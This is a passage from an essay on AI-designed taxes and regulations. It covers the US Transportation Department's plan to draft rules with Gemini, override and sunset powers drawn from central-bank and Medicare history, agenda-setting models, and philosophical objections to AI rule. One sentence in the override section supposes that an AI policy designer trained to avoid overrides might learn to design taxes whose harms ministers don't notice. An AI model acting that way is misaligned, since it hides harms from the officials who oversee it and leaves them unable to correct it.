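ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini. The department's top lawyer wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, and said, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Several employees were alarmed, since mistakes in these rules can kill people. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which makes Calo and Citron's concern about expertise more pressing.

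An authorized official, such as the transportation secretary or the head of the aviation agency, signs a US regulation, and the agency has to defend it in court whoever drafted it. Tech Policy Press argues that under the Transportation Department's plan, AI models would make decisions as well as draft rules. Another Notice & Comment post describes a hypothetical extreme in which a model picks the problem, chooses the rule, justifies it and rebuts the public's comments, with almost no review by officials. People could then sue over the rule, but the official who signed it would not have made the decision.

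Gemini's output at the demonstration was less ambitious. It looked like a notice of a proposed regulation and apparently included a justification, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

### Better decisions or better justifications

Caputo hopes that AI will make government more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand what an agency decided, why, and who is responsible. Regulation badly needs this, as a recent US revision of a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air, shows. It took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. An AI assistant that cites the official record could tell the mother on $200 why she gets nothing and help her write an objection the department would have to address. Courts and legislators could question the same record with little effort.

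In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) doubts that any of this would change decisions. Agencies often decide first and assemble the official reasoning afterwards, so an AI system would explain the official reasons clearly but miss the real ones. Unless officials' incentives change, Broughel expects only better-looking justifications.

AI-generated text could also make public comments less useful to agencies. In a survey of 52 US government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so an agency could infer that the sender had a stake in the rule and something useful to say. Once anyone can generate an expert-sounding comment, agencies may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will stop commenting. Fake comments were a problem even before generative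 AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agreed that legal reforms are probably necessary, but argued that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies directly. Such checks would help most where overseers can test a decision as well as read about it. An AI-designed rule is easier to test, because an outsider with the code can change the child benefit's objective from reducing the number of poor children to reducing the depth of their poverty, and see within hours who would gain.

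Broughel's worry still applies to the search. Since different pairs of welfare weight and elasticity can lead to the same top tax rate, an official who has already settled on a rate can pick whichever pair is easiest to defend. The official could also run the search forty times and publish only the run that gave the desired answer. A dossier describing that run alone would be accurate but misleading.

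To prevent this, the ministry could file its objective and main assumptions with an independent auditor before the first run, and the auditor could log every run after that. The ministry could still change the objective, but the minister would have to explain the change in public. Audits cost money, and Caputo accepts that if their cost rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will just be another layer of procedure. Someone with the power to act on the log would also have to read it. In Australia, the demands for money went out even though the lawyers' warning had been on file since 2014.

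## Override, sunset and amendment

If an audit log shows that an AI-designed tax rests on a bad assumption, somebody still needs the power to change the tax. With an override, a minister could suspend it for a few months. With a sunset clause, it would end on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. The legislature could also amend it, for example by correcting one number or choosing a new objective. Governments have made such powers too easy to use in some cases and too hard in others, in automatic rules designed without AI.

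### What an override should cost

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints the kind of central banker Rogoff recommended, who keeps inflation low but does too little in a crisis. The government therefore keeps the power to remove the banker, though using that power causes it problems, such as a damaging row in parliament.

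In the earlier inflation example, the government's weight on output is 0.5, the banker's is 0.1, and both want output 4% above its natural level. Suppose an oil shock, too rare to affect what people normally expect, would cut output by 6%. If the banker chooses inflation of π and the government would prefer π*, overruling the banker reduces the government's loss by 1.5 × (π* − π)². The government overrules the banker only if this reduction is greater than c, the loss that overruling itself causes the government. A banker who wants to avoid being overruled therefore keeps inflation within √(c / 1.5) points of π*.

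| Cost of overriding (c) | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation after the shock | Fall in output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

If the government can override the banker without penalty, having a banker makes no difference. With a penalty of 50, the government would never use its power, and output falls furthest. With a penalty of 5, the banker acts independently in ordinary years and partly gives way in the crisis. The government then never has to overrule the banker, but its power to do so still affects what the banker does.

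A tax schedule's rates stay the same however close a minister comes to suspending them, so the power to suspend them has an effect only when somebody uses it. Developers could train an AI policy designer to avoid overrides, but that might reward it for designing taxes whose harms ministers don't notice.

How much a government loses by breaking a rule also affects which rules it adopts. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers avoid strong commitments largely because they would lose a lot by breaking them. At the other extreme, the simulated voters in the LLM Economist could replace their planner every tax year, and with 100 workers they nearly always did.

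### Overruling a central bank

In 1961 the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, and the Canadian government publicly attacked each other's policies, and the government introduced a bill to declare Coyne's post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, explain that Coyne's successor took the job on condition that the law settle who had the final say. As a result, a 1967 change in the law gave the finance minister the power to direct the Bank.

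The table compares this power in the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) with the powers in Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, Part II of the UK's *Bank of England Act* (1998) and New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*.

| Country | Trigger | Who decides | What replaces the bank's policy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The minister and the Bank disagree | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | A written directive "in specific terms" | Set in the directive |
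| Australia | They disagree about what is best for the public | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | A policy set by order | None in the Act |
| United Kingdom | "Extreme economic circumstances" | Treasury | Treasury directions | 28 days unless both Houses approve, then three months in total |
| New Zealand, 2018 law | None specified | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | Different economic objectives | 12 months |

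According to the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*, no Canadian government has ever issued a directive. Kronick and colleagues add that people expect the governor to resign at once if a government does, which discourages governments from issuing one. Software can't resign in protest, but Australia's law suggests a substitute. The central bank's board must write a statement of its side of the dispute, and the government must put this before Parliament along with its own. The government must also formally accept responsibility for the new policy. The official who runs an AI-designed tax could have the same right to publish an objection.

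The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024) reports that no Australian government has used its override power either. An independent review recommended abolishing the power in 2023, and a bill would have abolished it for monetary policy. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, the economist Steven Hamilton defended it as a check that might matter in a national crisis. He recalled the 1930s, when the treasurer wanted to spend more and the Commonwealth Bank stood in the way. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the government eventually kept the power in a deal with the Greens. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* gave the bank new boards and a new overarching objective but left the override in place.

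Research on the British powers, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2020), finds that how far an override reduces independence depends largely on the procedure around it. Kronick and colleagues would require Canada's minister to put a directive to the House of Commons before issuing it, so that the opposition could question it and markets could react. Britain lets the Treasury act first and seek approval afterwards. Parliament can usually vote before changing an income tax, because the tax runs for a whole year. But a minister who discovers that a benefits formula is producing false debts, as Robodebt did, should be able to stop it that day.

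### The formula Congress kept overriding

Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had a payment rule that was easier to override than to repeal. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that tied the target for spending on doctors' services to growth in national income per person. If spending went over the target, the formula cut doctors' fees in later years.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) records that the SGR formula cut physicians' fees by 4.8% in 2002. From 2003 to April 2014, Congress passed 17 laws to override further cuts. Some lasted only a month, and Congress needed five to cover 2010. Three times that year, one override expired before the president signed the next, and once Congress had to backdate the new payments.

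The overrides postponed the cuts but did not cancel them. From 2006, each one required officials to calculate the next year's fees as if Congress had never intervened. If a formula calls for a 5% cut every year and a legislature freezes fees for three years on these terms, fees fall by 18.5% in the fourth year. By January 2012 the scheduled Medicare cut was 27.4%. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015) says most observers knew such cuts would never happen, though many doctors still worried.

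Repeal looked expensive because the Congressional Budget Office had to assume that existing law would take effect, so it compared repeal with a future in which doctors' fees were cut. In July 2012 it estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273.3 billion. By the next February its estimate had fallen to $138 billion, mainly because spending on doctors had grown more slowly than expected. Backer (2015) reports in *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts* that the Senate finally voted for repeal by 92 to 8, which prevented a 21.2% cut. The president signed the law on 16 April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the Act (2015).

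An override of an AI-designed tax should specify what happens when the override ends and who makes up the lost revenue. After two overrides in a row, the legislature should have to vote on the tax itself.

### Sweden's pension brake

In 2001 Sweden's parliament added an automatic brake to the public pension system. The main pension is an account that exists only on paper. Workers pay in 16% of their earnings, and the balance normally grows at the same rate as average wages. Every year officials calculate

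balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve funds) / pensions owed

If the ratio falls below 1, accounts and pensions grow more slowly until the system is back in balance. In *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system*, Settergren (2019) describes this brake as an attempt to manage a conflict between financial and social stability. Scherman (2023) writes that politicians wanted a system that could "stand unchanged until next Ice Age".

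Sweden's pension reserve funds lost 21.3% in 2008, and the balance ratio fell to 0.9672. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, explains that pensions would have fallen by 4.6% in 2010 under the existing rules, 3.3 points from the brake and the rest from slow wage growth. In October 2009, before the brake had reduced any pension, parliament decided to value the reserve funds at their average over three years instead of their latest price.

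| Projected change in pensions | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | −4.6% | −1.7% | +0.8% |
| Three-year average | −3.0% | −2.8% | −0.5% |

The smallest change in the law was highly technical, but it moved part of the pension cut from 2010, an election year, to the years after. By 2012 pensions would be about 6.2% below their 2009 level, compared with 5.5% under the original rule. Several government agencies objected that averaging made the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's health. But parliament voted on the change openly, and the brake still worked. RealClearPolicy's *Sweden's Self-Correcting Pay-As-You-Go Pension System* (2018) reports that workers' accounts shrank by 1.4% in 2010 and 2.7% in 2011.

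The crisis also exposed a flaw that averaging didn't fix. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, imagine that the brake reduces growth from 5% to 4% for two years, and that growth then runs at 6% for two years to catch up. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends up with 1,672 kronor, instead of the 1,668 they would have had without the brake, because the higher rate also applies to the new contributions. A pensioner's income returns to its old path by the fourth year, but they never get back what they lost in the first three. Barr and Diamond call the workers' gains unintended, and suggest keeping two sets of accounts and crediting workers with whichever is lower.

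### Sunset clauses and what follows them

A sunset clause takes effect on a set date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. It is meant to make legislators reconsider a rule, but there is little good evidence that it does.

Colorado put expiry dates on regulatory agencies in 1976, and 36 US states had passed such laws by 1981. About a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much time. Congress set the 2001 income-tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010, largely to satisfy a Senate budget rule. It extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. In July 2025 it made most of the 2017 cuts for individuals permanent. The tax deadlines forced votes, but the arguments were mainly about who would pay more if the cuts ended, and less about how well the cuts had worked.

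Canada's inflation target gets a more thorough review. Kronick and colleagues explain that the government and the Bank of Canada renew their agreement every five years, and that the Bank uses the cycle to study alternatives. It has repeatedly found no compelling case for abandoning the 2% target. This may mean the target is good, or that the Bank shouldn't be the only body to review its own framework.

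What happens after a rule expires affects each side's bargaining power beforehand. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Suppose most legislators want a top tax rate of 50%, and the ministry that runs the AI policy designer wants 70%. If the fallback is 45%, legislators will accept an offer of up to 55%, because 55% is no further from 50% than the fallback is. If the fallback is 35%, the ministry can get 65%. If expiry would leave the country with no income tax, the ministry can get 70%.

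Congress faced a similar situation at the start of 2013. If it had done nothing, rates would have risen for nearly everyone who paid income tax. Republicans who opposed any increase accepted a top rate of 39.6%, up from 35%, on income above $400,000 for single people, in return for keeping the lower rates for everyone else.

No fallback is neutral, but some are much worse than others. If the AI-designed tax continues after the sunset date, the sunset clause does nothing. If all income tax stops, legislators have to approve whatever the ministry offers. A better fallback is the last schedule that legislators wrote themselves, adjusted for inflation. Legislators should also be able to amend the ministry's offer and order their own runs of the AI designer, since the ministry's advantage in the example comes from being the only one to make proposals.

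### What is being amended

An AI-designed tax can change at several levels:

| What changes | Example | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A new estimate of how people respond to tax | The agency that runs the system, if tax bills barely change |
| Simulator | Adding people without jobs | Independent experts, then the legislature if the recommended tax changes |
| Rule class | Letting rates vary with age | The legislature |
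| Welfare weights | Counting a dollar to top earners as 30 cents instead of 50 | The legislature |
| Objective | Maximizing GDP instead of welfare | The legislature, with a delay before the change takes effect |

Monetary policy already has a hierarchy of this kind. In Britain, the *Bank of England Act 1998* fixes the objective of price stability, the Treasury sets an inflation target under that objective, and the Bank sets the interest rate to meet the target. New Zealand has a similar arrangement, and its government used an order, *Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee* (2021), to add its policy on house prices to the central bank's instructions. The order specified an end date of 13 February 2024.

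Even when the objective is set in statute, it can be changed quickly. In December 2023 New Zealand's parliament removed the central bank's employment objective. The Hugo Group's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Bill* notes that the bill went through every stage under urgency, a procedure that lets a government skip the usual waiting periods.

Officials can also get the effect of a high-level change by making a low-level one. Because different pairs of weight and elasticity give the same top rate, an official who isn't allowed to change the weights could get the same result as changing them by choosing a different estimate of the elasticity. Approval should therefore depend on how much people's taxes change as well as on what officials edit. There should also be a limit on the total change between votes, because an agency that may move a rate by half a point every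 year can move it by five points in a decade.

### Retraining without a vote

Suppose a law sets income tax at whatever rates the government's AI policy designer recommends. A contractor retrains the designer on newer survey data, and the top rate falls by three points. Nobody has amended the law, but people owe different amounts. Switching to a newer language model or rerunning the search from a different random starting point could also change the rates. Even a small change in the data can be enough, as it was for Athey and Wager's one-question rule.

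Version records would let outsiders trace such a change. For each release, the agency would keep everything needed to rerun it and the name of whoever approved it. It would also publish a digital fingerprint of the files, which would no longer match if anyone altered them.

Records only reveal a change after it happens. To prevent unapproved changes, the law can name a specific version, so that later versions have no legal force until the legislature adopts them. US agencies already do this with technical standards. A federal regulation can require builders to follow a particular edition of a private fire code, and newer editions don't apply until the agency approves them.

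Freezing the AI designer also keeps old mistakes in force, and it may be impossible if the AI runs on a company's servers, because AI companies regularly retire old models. Governments can avoid most of these problems by writing the tax rates into law. Changes to the software then won't affect anyone's tax until legislators pass a new schedule.

A trial period helps them decide. For a year, the tax office could calculate every bill under both the current and the proposed schedule, while people paid only the current one. This would show who gains and who loses, and might expose coding errors. It wouldn't show how people respond to the new schedule, because they would have no reason to change their working hours while still paying the current tax. A trial in one region would show this, but people with the same income on either side of the region's border would pay different amounts, and some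 might move.

### Lock-in

A legislature can have all these powers and still be unable to use them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that governments need ability as well as legitimacy, and call legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". For instance, a regulator can demand transparency but be unable to tell whether it has received it.

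If a treasury relies on an AI policy designer for 15 years, many of the economists who knew how to design a tax without it will have left. Their successors may know how to run the system but not how to replace it. The treasury could guard against this by keeping a small team that draws up its own tax schedule before every renewal. Legislators would then have an alternative to the AI's schedule, and the team would stay in practice.

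Dependence on a vendor can be just as hard to escape. A company that knows the government can't leave has little reason to keep its prices down or answer awkward questions. The contract should give the government its own copy of the simulator and the records, in a form that a competitor can use. It should also require a test in which another team reproduces the current tax from those files. Engin and colleagues point out that governments in the Global South often have the least leverage, because they depend on infrastructure that others control and systems that others designed.

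Later generations also inherit a tax whose objective they never chose. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that every law should expire after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who passed it would be dead. Madison replied that constant expiry would make property insecure, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly accept it.

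Madison's reply, that people tacitly consent to a law by not repealing it, works better for an ordinary tax than for one that only a vendor understands. Not repealing a law is weak evidence of consent if nobody knows how to replace it. Requiring regular renewal helps if the government has kept the staff and records it would need to realistically refuse.

### A worked example

A hypothetical law enacts a three-rate income tax, with a top rate of 57% on income above $200,000. It records that an AI policy designer found the schedule using a weight of 0.5 on top earners and an elasticity of 0.25. As in the earlier examples, a is 1.5. The law expires after five years, and the fallback is the previous schedule, adjusted for inflation. The agency may adjust the rates itself only if nobody's tax changes by more than 0.5% of their income at a time, or 1% in total since the last vote.

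In the third year, new data suggest that the elasticity is really 0.35:

1. The statistics office publishes the estimate and its evidence, and outsiders have 60 days to challenge them.
2. The agency reruns the search with only that number changed, using several random starting points. An independent auditor logs every run. The recommended top rate falls to 49%.
3. Someone earning $300,000 would pay about $8,000 less, or 2.7% of their income. This is over the limit, so the agency can't make the change itself.
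4. For a year, the tax office calculates bills under both schedules and publishes the differences by income group. It also reports that revenue from top earners would fall by about 6%, and the ministry has to say who would make up the difference.
5. The legislature votes on the rates. It can adopt 49%, choose another rate or keep 57%. With the new elasticity, keeping 57% implies a weight of 0.3 on top earners instead of 0.5, so the ministry has to tell legislators that leaving the tax alone would also change whose gains count.
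6. If the legislature adopts 49%, the new rate starts with the next tax year. The agency keeps the old release so that anyone can rerun it.

If a recession begins during the trial, the finance minister can reduce the rates by a published order. The order lapses after 28 days, or after three months if the legislature approves it. The minister must state in the order how the government will replace the revenue and which rates will apply when the order ends. A second consecutive order triggers a vote on the tax itself.

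Before the law expires, the treasury's own team presents a schedule designed without the AI system. Legislators can enact either schedule, amend one of them or accept the fallback.

The whole procedure takes well over a year, which is too slow for obvious errors such as a misplaced decimal point. The law should let the agency correct them at once and report the corrections to the legislature. A determined majority could repeal the procedure in a day, as New Zealand's use of urgency suggests. Like the override in Lohmann's model, the procedure protects people mainly by making a hasty change politically damaging to the majority.

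## Whether delegation erodes or improves democratic authorship

A legislature that can suspend, amend and repeal an AI-designed tax has the last word on it. Whether citizens can regard the tax as their own making also depends on how much of the earlier work they gave away. AI can take on four roles:

| Role | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows who would gain and lose under taxes that people have written | Write the options and choose one |
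| Proposing | Writes one or more tax schedules | Choose among them |
| Selecting | Picks the schedule that becomes law | Set the objective, and repeal the result if they dislike it |
| Running | Changes the rates as the economy changes | Set the objective, and step in if something goes wrong |

A government can drift from letting software propose options to letting it select them, without deciding to. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites Poland, where software recommended how to allocate help for unemployed people. Clerks were supposed to review the recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them, so the software did nearly all of the selecting even though its official role was only to make proposals.

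### The power to propose

Whoever writes the only proposal has power even if other people must approve it. In the earlier example of a sunset clause, a bad fallback let a ministry pass a higher tax than most legislators wanted. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, had school budgets in mind. Suppose the median voter wants to spend $5 million on schools, and spending falls to zero if voters reject the superintendent's budget. If this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, $10 million is exactly as bad as nothing. Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, so a budget of $10 million passes. Without that assumption, the superintendent asks for slightly less and still nearly doubles what the median voter wanted. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, the limit is

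highest budget that passes = 2 × median voter's ideal − fallback

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the superintendent knows exactly what voters will accept. A real superintendent has to guess and would probably ask for less to be safe. An AI policy designer with good simulated voters could make that margin much smaller. If officials told it to find the largest budget that would pass, it would find one close to $10 million.

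Rival proposals reduce this power. If an opposition party proposes $8 million, the median voter prefers that to $10 million, and someone else can then win by proposing $6 million. Competition between proposers who want to win pushes the budget towards $5 million.

A better fallback also helps, as in the sunset example, and Oregon tested one for school budgets. Without a vote, a school district there could raise only an amount based on a 1916 figure that grew by 6% a year, so voters who rejected a budget in the 1970s could be left with very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that it sharply limited districts' ability to use the threat of the fallback to win approval for large budgets. For an AI-designed tax, a citizens' assembly could write the fallback before the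 ministry starts its search.

A good fallback may not be enough if the same ministry can keep making new offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. Suppose the policies are taxes P, Q, R and S, listed from the ministry's most to least preferred, and S is in force.

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
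|---|---|
| Ann | S, P, Q, R |
| Bob | Q, R, S, P |
| Cal | R, S, P, Q |

The ministry can make three offers before the budget deadline. It offers R in place of S, the existing tax, then Q in place of R, then P in place of Q. A majority prefers each new tax to the one before, so the voters end up with P, although all three prefer S to P.

They can't avoid P by looking ahead. If they reject R, the ministry has two offers left, enough to move them from S to R and then to Q. If they accept R, the remaining two offers lead to P. Ann and Cal prefer P to Q, so they vote for R.

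Ali and colleagues prove that a sole proposer with enough rounds gets its favourite policy whatever the fallback, provided that every other policy has an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds for policies with three or more dimensions, and it holds when voters are dividing money. A schedule with seven tax rates has seven dimensions, while a flat tax has one. Limiting an AI policy designer to simple rules can therefore also limit the power of whoever makes the proposals. Speed increases that power, because a ministry that can produce a new schedule in minutes can make more offers before a deadline. The earlier remedy of letting legislators order their own runs of the designer would work better if opposition parties and citizens' groups could do the same and put their schedules to a vote.

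### If the machine really is better

Some people would go further and let AI select and run policies. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, wrote a careful argument for this, with the AI Economist as an example of what might become possible. (Sætra later led the criticism of the name "Democratic AI".) Readers are asked to imagine a "magical decision box" that nobody understands but that has beaten human experts in rigorous tests. The argument has three premises:

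1. Policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and working out those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. The policies that are best by that standard should be put into effect.
3. In certain areas, including complex economic questions, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies.

It would follow that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra considers five objections.

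| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied | Few people take part in making policy now, and debates about basic values might be easier to join |
| People won't see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it | They would choose its goals, perhaps with tools like WeBuildAI |
| Computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
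| Nobody can fully understand how the AI decides | Politicians don't fully understand their experts either, and can judge both by results |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | The law could hold a human council or the AI's producers responsible |

Sætra's defence requires that people control society's basic goals, that a group of people supervise the AI, and that there be a way to take over if it fails. Sætra also points out that companies make real AI systems, so giving power to AI partly means giving power to those companies. In a more recent article, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, Sætra is more cautious and says the search for technological solutions to democracy's problems might be futile.

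The replies are quite persuasive against the third objection. They are weaker on judging an AI system by its results, because nobody can directly observe whether a tax has raised social welfare. The second premise also leaves out who is entitled to put the best policy into effect. The first two objections are about whether people would be satisfied and see the government as legitimate, so answering them doesn't show that the government has a right to rule.

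### Politics inside the bureaucracy

Sætra's plan also depends on separating goals, which people choose, from means, which AI finds. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue that goals and means aren't separate in government. Their example is the US Work Projects Administration, which in the 1930s had to balance stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. Conflicts like this come up at every level of an agency, and officials keep revising both their goals and their methods as they work. An AI system can find the best policy once someone has decided how much one goal is worth in terms of another, but optimization can't determine that trade-off.

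One reply is that a legislature could set all the exchange rates in advance, as welfare weights do for income. This works for conflicts the legislature has foreseen. But suppose an AI-designed benefit pays less to people with savings, and officials discover that some disabled claimants are saving for a wheelchair. The officials have to decide whether the legislature meant the rule to cover such savings. Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that human officials use odd cases to understand a policy better, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with misplaced confidence.

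Newer models may handle unusual cases much better than Farrell and Shalizi expect. Their argument about trade-offs doesn't depend on the models' limits, because a more capable system would still need a decision about whose claim comes first. They also see uses for AI in government, such as combining records scattered across many offices and translating one department's jargon for another. Translation can lose information, though, because different words sometimes reflect real differences in how departments work.

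### What good results leave out

Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two kinds of objection to it. Instrumental objections hold that experts might serve the public badly or increase inequality. Others hold that epistocracy wrongs people by imposing values on them or dominating them, even if the results are good. If an AI system did make better decisions, only the second kind of objection would remain.

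**Equal say.** Thomas Christiano's argument, set out in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People disagree about what those interests require, and everyone's judgment is fallible and biased towards their own experience.
3. People need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals.
4. While they disagree, an equal say in common decisions is the way to treat them as equals that all of them can see.

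If a government lets an AI system choose its taxes, citizens don't have the equal share of influence that Christiano argues for. The government could reply that they are still equal because nobody has a say. Sætra makes a similar point, that people would be equally excluded from making policy and equally free to debate its goals. But the subjects of an absolute monarch are equal in this sense too. In practice, influence wouldn't be equal anyway, since the people who choose the objective and train the system would have far more of it than everyone else. The reply is stronger if citizens vote on the objective, though they would still lose their say over everything it leaves open.

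In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He assumes that power over people must be justified in terms that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are, so no group can justify its power by claiming to be wise. Democracy doesn't require anyone to accept that someone else is wiser. As *Beyond Personhood* (2024) summarizes this view, the procedure that produced a democratic decision can make it legitimate even if it is incorrect. The procedure must still tend to produce good decisions, so Estlund doesn't recommend deciding by coin toss.

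Mulligan replies that democracy would fail this standard too, since reasonable people can also object to being ruled by an ignorant majority. If every form of government fails the standard, it can't be a reason to prefer one of them. Estlund also worries that any educated elite might share unnoticed biases, because its members come disproportionately from certain groups. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* answers that some forms of epistocracy avoid this problem and that the rest of the objection relies on doubtful empirical assumptions. An AI system could pick up similar biases from its training data, even though it doesn't belong to a social class.

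Estlund's argument seems to apply to some parts of tax design more than to others. If an AI system predicted tax revenue more accurately than the treasury for ten years, reasonable people would find it hard to doubt its skill at forecasting, because everyone agrees on what counts as an accurate forecast. No such record could show that it chose the right welfare weights, because people disagree about what would count as right.

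**Domination.** Philip Pettit's theory, developed in *On the People's Terms* (2012), holds that people are unfree when they depend on a power they can't control. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could become cruel at any time. Applied to taxes, the argument is:

1. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices and you have no control over how they do it, even if they treat you well.
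2. A state has to interfere in people's choices, for instance by taxing them.
3. It avoids dominating them only if they share control over how it does so.
4. Citizens would not have that control over a state whose AI system set taxes without an effective check.

Some person can usually change an AI system's software or its objective, and citizens would depend on that person's goodwill. This weakens the defense that software can't be a master because it has no will of its own. A better reply is that this argument against AI rule applies only to power without checks. A legislature that can override the system, end it on a fixed date and design a tax without it keeps control, at least in law.

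Legal control may not be enough if, as Revel and Pénigaud fear, people stop feeling entitled to challenge a system they believe is wiser than they are. Legislators who have never rejected a tax the system designed might have good reasons to trust it, or might have lost the confidence to disagree.

**Moral achievement.** Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI, and offers another. No form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. One way to set out the argument is:

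1. It is valuable for a people to achieve morally important things together.
2. Doing the right thing counts as a people's achievement only if it results from that people's own judgment and effort.
3. Under AI rule, the important decisions result from the AI system's judgment.
4. The people therefore lose something valuable even if every decision is correct.

Suppose two countries abolish child poverty, one after decades of campaigning and argument, the other because its AI system calculated that it should. Children in both are equally well fed, but only the first country has much reason to be proud. However, if democratic debate delays a good benefit by ten years, the poorest people go without it so that everyone else has a chance of an achievement. It's hard to believe that collective achievement could outweigh such great harm, but it might be a reason to accept a slightly worse tax that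 people designed themselves. People can also achieve something with the help of tools. Citizens do more than approve an AI system's answer if they argue about what they owe poor children, use the system to compare benefits and then choose one.

All four arguments count mainly against letting AI select or run a rule. They are largely compatible with AI that informs people or gives them several proposals to choose from.

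### How AI could give people more control

Voters who don't know what a tax will do have limited control over what they are choosing. A simulator open to everyone might help by showing within minutes how an amendment to a tax bill would affect a nurse, a pensioner or a shop owner. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study using evidence from Thailand, keeps competing goals separate instead of combining them into one score, so people can see the trade-offs and decide between them. But better technical performance, according to the study, "does not automatically confer legitimacy".

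In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) take a similar position. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but think the models could strengthen public debate by helping people find information and hold leaders to account.

AI might also reduce the influence of organized interests. Tax codes accumulate exemptions partly because small groups with a lot at stake lobby harder than the many people who each lose a little. An AI system that optimizes a published objective should add an exemption only if it raises the score, so any exemption that legislators add afterwards is easier to notice. Lobbyists would instead try to influence the objective, the simulator or the data. Farrell and Shalizi describe how Chinese provincial officials manipulated economic statistics because their superiors used them to judge performance, and they expect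 similar manipulation wherever an AI system writes the reports.

Putting a machine that cannot be bribed in charge of public decisions may do little to prevent corruption. In September 2025, Albania's government appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Three months later, the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders.

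The evidence on wider participation is more encouraging. Before Japan's lower house election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals and collect reactions. Wichers reports in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that the chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and gathered over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a significant minority of voters worried about the social programmes it paid for. Team Mirai decided to represent them and won 11 seats with over three million votes. The party's politicians made that choice, and voters could reward or punish them for it. The chatbot had a list of blocked terms and ran on a model from Anthropic, an American company, so both its developers and Anthropic could limit which subjects it discussed.

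AI can make it easier for citizens to write laws as well as comment on them. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects it to help with drafting popular initiatives, collecting signatures and persuading voters. This would weaken a ministry's monopoly on proposals. But Altman fears that a well-funded group could use the same tools to fake popular support and rush a measure through before opponents could organize. To get the benefit while avoiding a rushed vote, a country could make AI drafting tools available to everyone and keep a long debate period before the vote.

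### The Habermas Machine

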